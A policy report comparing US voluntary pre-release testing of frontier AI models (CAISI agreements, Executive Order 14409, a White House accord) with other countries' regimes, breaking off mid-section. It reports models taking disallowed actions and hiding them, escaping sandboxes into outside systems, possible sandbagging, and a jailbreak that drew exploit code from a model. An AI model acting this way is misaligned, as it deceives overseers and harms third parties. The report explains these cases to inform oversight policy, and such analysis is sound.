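# Voluntary and Mandatory Testing of AI Models Before Release: The United States Compared, and the Prospects for Agreement with Britain and Other Allies

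## What testing before release involves and who does it

Pre-deployment testing examines an AI model's capabilities and safeguards before its developer, the company that trained it, releases it to the public or to outside customers. The developer does most of the testing. Governments have wanted a part in it since 2023, chiefly because the most capable models can help people do things that states already treat as national security threats, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. The United States relies on voluntary arrangements, which a developer can refuse or leave without a legal penalty. The European Union imposes binding duties on developers. Britain has a government testing institute with a large technical staff but no power to demand a model from anyone.

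The models at issue are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. That description is loose, and each law or programme sets its own threshold. In the United States, an important one comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order creates a category called the "covered frontier model" and lets the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide how capable a model must be to qualify. Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the category.

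### From training to public release

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, went through most of the usual stages of testing before release in early 2026. Anthropic described them in a system card. A system card is a technical report on how a developer built, tested and deployed a model, as the Norwegian research institute Simula explains in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

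During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals. Anthropic calls these snapshots and tests several of them, so testing begins well before the model is finished. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview made Anthropic worry that the model might damage the company's infrastructure. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours to review a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations. In April it released the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work and withheld it from general sale, a restriction that its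 written safety policy did not require.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor, this time with a version for the public. The model came in two configurations with identical weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted organisations, while Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with added classifiers, programs that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model answers instead. The company kept this split in November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

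The government can test a model at several points on this path. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may ask while a model is still under development whether it will count as covered. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which can happen long before the public release. The developer's own staff start using the model even earlier. If the order had existed in early 2026, Anthropic's staff would already have been using Mythos Preview when a 30-day window before its April release opened. Testing can also continue after release. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling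 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What testers look for

Much of the testing concerns dangerous capabilities. Cyber tests are fairly direct, since a tester can give the model some software and see whether it breaks in. Biology is harder to test because testers can't build a weapon to check whether the model's help would work. They instead measure "uplift", meaning how much more people can do with the model than without it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked experts to compare the model's help with that of specialists of varying skill, and had biology PhD graduates work through the same scenarios.

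The trial for Mythos 5.2 gave mixed results. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card's figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These low scores probably deserve more weight than the participants' statements, which are opinions about what they would have managed alone. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled, and NIST's draft guide is open for comment until February 2027.

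In other tests, testers try to get round the safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests. A method of doing this is called a jailbreak, and a single method that works on almost any forbidden request is a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic in Quartz (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations spent thousands of hours on such attacks before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, and found no universal jailbreak.

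Testers also look for behaviour that neither the user nor the developer wanted. On rare occasions, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview take clearly disallowed actions, and even more rarely the model appeared to try to conceal them. An outside tester saw a later version, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

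Developers could in principle do all of this alone. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced agreements with the American and British testing bodies, gives the usual reason for involving governments: they have national security expertise that companies lack. A company can hire a virologist, for example, but would have a harder time learning what a hostile state is working on.

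### What testers get to see

The most limited form of access is the public interface, where a tester sends requests as a customer would, with every safeguard on. This shows what an ordinary user could obtain but much less about what the model can do, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered.

To measure what a model can do without safeguards, testers need a version that lacks them. Anthropic makes one during training, which it calls "helpful only". For Mythos 5, it gave outside evaluators a version trained against harmful answers, a version without that training, or both. The unguarded version matters because an attacker may obtain it. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing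 the weights.

Deeper access includes internal documents. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part in the federal framework to face questions about their models' architecture, training data and the results of their own attacks on the models. These documents let a government check whether the developer tested well, which a few weeks with the model may not reveal. Sharing them also creates a risk for both sides. The Service warns that sensitive model details, once concentrated in federal systems, could become a target for attackers.

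### What a result can show

If a tester gets a model to break into a well-defended system, that shows the model can do it. A failed attempt shows only that this tester did not succeed with the tools and time available. Someone with a better prompt or more computing power may succeed a month later. Anthropic had full access to its own model, Mythos Preview, and every reason to test it thoroughly, yet it admitted in the model's card that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

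Testing before release can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, and each run is independent. The chance that 1,000 test runs miss it entirely is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. A tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This rate is realistic, since Anthropic reported a class of misbehaviour in Mythos 5.1 that appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A popular model produces enough output for a fault that rare to appear every day.

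Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Developers worry in particular about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. The Mythos 5 system card covers both problems and describes experiments that suppress the model's internal signs of recognising an evaluation. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which is only partly reassuring because the monitoring could have missed it.

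Tests can also mislead in the other direction. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in one simulation Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour. The drop between versions is probably more informative than either number.

Test scores now play a smaller part in the decision that follows testing than they once did. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that they no longer distinguished safe models from unsafe ones, so the company relied on trends and on reports from its own staff. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stayed below its higher threshold for biological weapons, but called this finding "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these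 cards, describes the process as gathering data and then going by feel. He thinks most of the decisions are right, but disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 does not cross its threshold for speeding up AI research.

Governments have no settled method for testing AI models before release. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Two competent agencies could therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

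### The public bodies

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's main point of contact for developers who want their models tested. It is part of NIST. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it its present role, with more emphasis on the commercial potential of AI (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies have followed the order unevenly, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST now titles the centre's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but the older abbreviation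 is still more familiar.

CAISI tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks in unclassified settings, under agreements that companies enter "on a voluntary basis", in NIST's words. Its remit also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios first reported in *Scoop* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In June the House Science Committee (2026) published the text of a bill that would establish a similar centre by statute, which would make such reshuffles harder.

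The National Security Agency is the arm of the US defence department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Under the order, it also decides which AI models count as covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), pointed out that it is odd for an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, to have this role. The agency uses classified tests to make the decision and shares results with developers as it sees fit. The order gives it no power to make a developer submit a model.

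Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff, some recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it cannot compel a company to hand over a model without new legislation. Its access depends on goodwill, and that access lapsed for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after the White House asked developers to hold new models back.

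Of these bodies, only the EU AI Office has a binding law to apply. The European Commission created it in 2024 within its own administration to supervise general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can demand information from developers and fine them.

### Four questions inside one

People usually ask whether testing is voluntary or mandatory, as if a country had to choose once. The phrase covers four separate questions:

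1. Must the developer test the model?
2. Must it disclose what it found?
3. Must it give a government access?
4. May the state stop the release?

A law can include any of these measures without the others. If it only requires testing, the developer can keep the results private. If it also requires disclosure, a company can still comply in full by publishing the results of weak tests. Access lets officials run their own tests, but if they find something alarming, they may have no power to do more than persuade the developer to act. The power to stop a release also varies. A government might be able to order a model off the market after its release. Under an approval regime, or licensing, the developer cannot release the model until an authority approves it.

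Executive Order 14409 imposes none of the first three duties. On the power to stop a release, the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. It does not change any authority agencies hold under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

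## What US developers have voluntarily agreed to

No federal law requires American developers to let the government test a frontier model. The government relies instead on three overlapping arrangements that developed separately. CAISI has signed testing agreements with individual developers since 2024. Executive Order 14409 led to a framework, completed in August 2026, for models with advanced cyber capabilities. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on how they would control and audit their own models. Membership differs among the three. Microsoft, for example, has an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta did sign it, but is not named in the August 2024 or May 2026 announcements of CAISI agreements.

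### The agreements with CAISI

The earliest agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do together and is usually less binding than a contract. Each agreement gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and each company would also study how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to both companies' models.

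NIST presented these agreements as building on President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on developers' earlier promises to his administration. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The agreements remained in place, so presumably both the companies and the new administration saw some use in them.

In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. This description indicates the direction of the changes but not which clauses changed. The change in tone is clearer. In 2024 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, talked about advancing "the science of AI safety". By 2026, MeriTalk reported, CAISI was listing a clear understanding in government of "the state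 of international AI competition" among the benefits of its agreements.

The same announcement, on 5 May 2026, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the companies. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Access to these versions is the most valuable kind for measuring what a model can do, but the word "may" suggests that developers can choose whether to provide it.

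Microsoft has described its agreement in more detail than most developers have. Besides testing the company's models and safeguards, the two sides will develop methods for "adversarial assessments", meaning tests that look for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways the system can fail. They plan to build shared datasets and procedures so that other testers can reproduce the results. Microsoft's red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, is also contributing tools for detecting models that someone has tampered with. Much of this work is research rather than inspection, and because testing methods are still unsettled, the research may do more good in the long run than any single evaluation.

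The public learns little about the results of this testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. MeriTalk's report of that total does not say how many evaluations came before a release, how many found a serious problem or whether any developer changed a model as a result. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing. Some of what the public does learn comes from the developers. Anthropic, for instance, reported that government testers had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Companies have much more reason to publicise a good result like this than a bad one.

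It is also unclear how a developer would leave. NIST's 2024 announcement gives no term, notice period or exit procedure. No statute requires developers to cooperate, so one that stopped sending models would probably break no law, though its duties of confidentiality might continue. With only five companies taking part, officials would notice within one release cycle that a model had not arrived, and they have other ways to put pressure on the developer.

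It is also unclear whom the developers are dealing with in government. They signed with a technical agency that specialises in measurement. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported in November 2026 that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on unnamed sources, but it fits a plan, reported in October, to move three senior CAISI officials there. If political staff can see or steer the evaluations, developers may become warier about what they hand over, and outsiders will have less reason to trust a favourable result.

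### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The part of the order on frontier models takes up less than a page of the *Federal Register*. In the White House text, three departments share the lead: the Treasury, the defence department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the process. The offices they had to consult included the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, although CAISI had already done 40 evaluations.

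#### The benchmark and the threshold

Clause (a) requires the departments to develop and maintain a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and calls for a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the defence department.

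Secrecy prevents developers from training a model to pass the tests, and hostile states from learning from them which abilities worry the United States most. But developers can't work out whether their models will meet the threshold, and independent researchers can't check whether the tests measure what they should. The clause slightly reduces these problems by letting the government share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It doesn't set the threshold as a number, so the Director can raise or lower it without a new order.

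#### Asking whether a model counts

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework in terms of what developers "would be able to" do. A developer could first ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition of a covered model. If it does not, the rest of the clause does not apply, because the early access and the choice of partners concern covered models only. Nothing in section 3 obliges a developer to submit a model for this decision.

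#### Access for up to 30 days

A developer with a covered model can then give the government access to it for "up to 30 days", so it could offer only ten. The government must meet conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The clause does not specify the form of access, which could be the public interface, a version of the model without safeguards, or the weights. These would allow very different tests.

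The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many accounts wrongly refer to public release instead. The summary of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), for example, describes previews before models reach the public. The Congressional Research Service quotes the correct wording in one passage but in another refers to agencies having time to probe models "before public release".

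The two readings can give start dates for the government's window that are months apart. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December. Under the order, the window opens on 1 September at the earliest. On the common reading, it would open on 1 November, a month after the banks had started using the model.

The earlier date gives agencies access to the model before any other outside partner has it, which is better for security. It also has a drawback that the reports don't mention. A developer may still be building safeguards for the public version, such as the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5, when it gives the model to its partners. If the government tested the weights in September, it would learn nothing about classifiers finished in November, and section 3 provides no second testing window before public release.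 CAISI's agreements could fill that gap for the five companies that have them, because those agreements refer to public release.

The clause also provides no date to count back from if a developer skips the partner release and goes straight to the public. Officials would presumably count from the public release instead, but the text does not specify this.

#### Choosing the partners together

Developers can also work with the government to select the trusted partners who get early access. The framework's stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, such as power and banking.

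If defenders get a model that finds security flaws some weeks before attackers have anything comparable, they can find and repair the flaws in their own systems. Section 2 of the order therefore directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which ones are real and distribute patches. This focus on defenders is probably why the order ties the 30 days to the partner release rather than the public release.

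Joint selection is a significant concession for a developer, though, because it would give officials a say in which companies get a valuable product before their competitors. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group of partners. Under this clause, officials would help draw up such a list. The order does not specify who prevails if the developer and the government disagree, or define a trusted partner. It neither includes nor excludes foreign governments, an omission that matters for Britain.

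#### The clause disclaiming a licence

Under clause (c), nothing in the section allows officials to make developers obtain a licence, a permit or advance clearance before they build a new AI model, publish it or supply it to others.

Clause (c) protects developers less than its wording suggests. It limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies hold under other laws, including the one the administration used against Anthropic. Section 5 also contains a standard provision that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. So if an official treated the framework as a licence, the developer could not sue under clause (c) and would need to find another law that the official had broken.

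#### What the order leaves out

The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so the 30 days never start for a model that is dangerous only in biology or chemistry, although CAISI's evaluations cover those fields. The order's focus on cyber capabilities continues a shift in emphasis that the Congressional Research Service describes, from AI safety in the sense used in Biden's order, such as giving models human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks.

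The Service also notes that the framework could fail to meet its own goals if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. The short review is probably the least serious of these problems for cyber capabilities, because testers can automate much of the work and run it thousands of times in a month. Funding may be a larger problem, since the order provides no new money and the Service finds it unclear what resources agencies will have for technical tasks such as building the benchmark.

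Three days after the order, Trump issued a related memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The defence department is therefore helping to test models that it is also trying to acquire. This gives it a strong interest in knowing exactly what the models can do, and some interest in not delaying them for long.

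### A finished framework that the public can't read

The departments finished the framework on time. On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details, and the administration planned to discuss it with companies the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the tests measure offensive cyber capabilities and that talks on the next steps had already begun. A few days later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a process that could influence how companies develop advanced AI, though many of its details remained confidential.

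The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on it again. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The public knows that the framework exists, that officials call it voluntary, and that it concerns hacking. The order is the best guide to everything else, but it describes only what the framework should allow. What happens when a model scores badly matters to both developers and citizens, but it is not publicly known. The developer might be asked to wait for an answer before releasing the model, or to fix particular problems, or might not be asked to do anything.

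The order requires part of this secrecy because it classifies the benchmarking process. Publishing the test questions would ruin the test. But clause (b), which covers how developers take part, does not require classification, so the administration could publish the procedure, the conditions of access and the names of the participants while keeping the benchmark secret. Until it does, outsiders cannot check whether the framework keeps the promise in clause (c). For example, a rule that developers must wait for a reply would come close to preclearance.

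### The accord of 29 September 2026

On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with them. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that he published it the same day as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI. It is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives who signed were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

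A series of accidents led to the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models also reached beyond the intended environment. In these cases, testing on the companies' own premises had itself created a risk, and a government evaluation shortly before release would have come too late to prevent it.

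#### The four commitments

The accord starts with controls inside the company. As quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it says companies are to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, where alignment means whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The monitoring should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which makes it broader than the executive order. The companies also agree to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

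Each company must then assign an internal team to check that the controls work and that problems are fixed. Any such team answers to the people it is checking, and they can ignore its warnings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the company ignored them.

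The remaining commitments seem to be meant for that difficulty. An independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. An independent committee of the company's board then receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find. Large banks manage risk in a broadly similar way, with independent reviews of their controls and oversight by a board committee. But banks also have government supervisors who can examine their books on site, and the accord has no equivalent.

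#### How far it binds anyone

The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". He justified leaving the companies to police themselves by saying that models are very complex and that it is very hard to have someone come in and "get into" them. That argument is odd, because government testers already do this work, though they find it difficult. His administration's own testing centre had reported more than 40 evaluations by May.

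The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

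A public promise can have some legal weight even without a penalty clause. The Federal Trade Commission acts against companies that deceive their customers, and it could in principle treat a safety promise that a company never meant to keep as deception. But Duball noted that Trump left the Commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, so this route is unreliable for now.

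#### The dates agreed in December

The September text set no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, met the six companies, and the White House published a timetable that evening. The White House statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September text had xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the timetable.

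| Step each company has agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Safety monitoring team set up inside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| Plan and timetable for technical controls announced | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for the controls adopted | 31 January 2027 |
| Compliance review by independent directors (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

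The dates make the accord easier to judge, since anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But they are undemanding, because a company only has to sign a contract to hire an auditor and, as Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The commitment to hold the board meeting is weaker still, since each company only "will aim" to hold it, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

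The schedule is also a little awkward, because the companies are to hire auditors by the end of December but need not have minimum standards for their controls until a month later. For the first few weeks, the auditors may have no firm standard to measure the companies against. They could use that time to help shape the standards, which would be practical, but they would then be auditing a scheme they had partly designed.

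### A company's audit and a government's test

Review by the accord's "independent auditors" is different from the testing that CAISI and the NSA do, and a model could pass one and fail the other. News reports tend to treat the two as the same.

A government tester examines what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a bank's network, and what an attacker could get out of it once the safeguards are gone. An auditor under the accord checks whether the company's controls operate as intended. Suppose a developer promises that its monitoring system will flag 95% of requests for help with hacking. An auditor who confirmed that figure could rightly approve the control, even though the model might still be the most capable hacking tool in the world and the remaining 5% might be enough to do serious damage. A government test would find the capability but might reveal nothing about how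 the company supervises its staff, which an auditor would look into.

Another difference is that the company picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor who is too strict may lose a client. Financial auditing has the same problem, which the United States addresses, imperfectly, through a public board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The accord sets up no such body and requires no qualification for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees this as a loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that provides accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the question is still a good one.

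An outside firm can examine a company's records and interview its engineers, but it will seldom have the government's intelligence or the classified tests that the executive order calls for. A government agency can have both. Its staff also do not depend on the developer for future fees, though the agency may face political pressure, as the reports about CAISI and the White House suggest.

A final difference is that the government receives the results of a CAISI evaluation, while the auditor's findings under the accord go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four commitments requires the company to publish those findings or pass them to the government, even if they are alarming.

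The two could converge to some extent. The accord allows for an external "auditor or evaluator", and a company could choose a specialist laboratory that tests models directly. The December statement is also looser than the September text, since it has the auditor monitoring "model safety" in general. A company could read this as inviting real capability tests, but one that preferred a review of its paperwork could still reasonably claim to have kept its word.

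### The four questions answered

The four questions from the previous section get these answers under each arrangement:

| Question | CAISI agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer test the model? | No. CAISI evaluates models that the developer supplies. | No. The government assesses cyber capabilities if the developer asks. | The developer has promised to monitor capabilities and alignment. The accord prescribes no test before release. |
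| Must it disclose what it found? | The public descriptions mention information-sharing but no duty to publish. | The order contains no such duty. It provides for the government to share its own assessments with developers. | Only inside the company, to the board committee. |
| Must it give a government access? | The developer has agreed to give access before and after public release. No law compels it. | No. It may give access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. | No. |
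| May the state stop the release? | Nothing in the public descriptions gives CAISI this power. | Not under section 3. Powers under other laws remain. | No. |

On paper, all three arrangements are voluntary. The CAISI agreements come closest to a real commitment to give the government access. The accord's terms are more demanding during training, when several of the recent accidents happened. The executive order is the only one of the three that defines a class of models and sets a period for review.

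Some models could get past all three. If Meta built a model that was poor at hacking but could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, it would fall below the NSA's threshold. Meta could ask CAISI to test the model, but Meta is not among the five developers named in CAISI's announcements. The accord would then be the only remaining check, and it relies on Meta's own controls, an auditor hired by Meta and a committee of Meta's board.

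## When voluntary review works like a licence

Three events in 2026 make it doubtful that American developers are free to refuse the government's voluntary arrangements. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the White House's request. In October a White House task force told developers that they were obliged to report accidents. Critics call the result a de facto licence, meaning that developers cannot in practice release a model without permission, even though no law requires it.

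### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls, tell a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal bases for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.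 The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick also warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

The letter barred foreign nationals everywhere from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could in theory have kept using them, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It announced this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the letter as the first known use of export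 controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, which had damaged the government's trust.

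Anthropic gave a very different account. It complained that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested the Amazon technique on other models, and all of them could produce the same exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives, who had less at stake, signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

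### How the controls ended

The department lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to a copy of his letter reported by Fortune (2026). Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring access to trusted partners first makes some sense, because the government could vet a list of infrastructure operators but not the general public. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether, and both models returned on 1 July.

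In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department shut the model down.

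Anthropic also promised to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In its own announcement Anthropic offered more, including earlier government access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, and computing power for government tests. Anthropic had already been cooperating in some of these ways for nearly two years, so the shutdown doesn't fully explain these commitments. But a company whose flagship product is off the market is in a poor position to refuse. Lutnick later used the language of a licensing authority, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve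 Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. He wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. The framework that Executive Order 14409 calls for did not yet exist.

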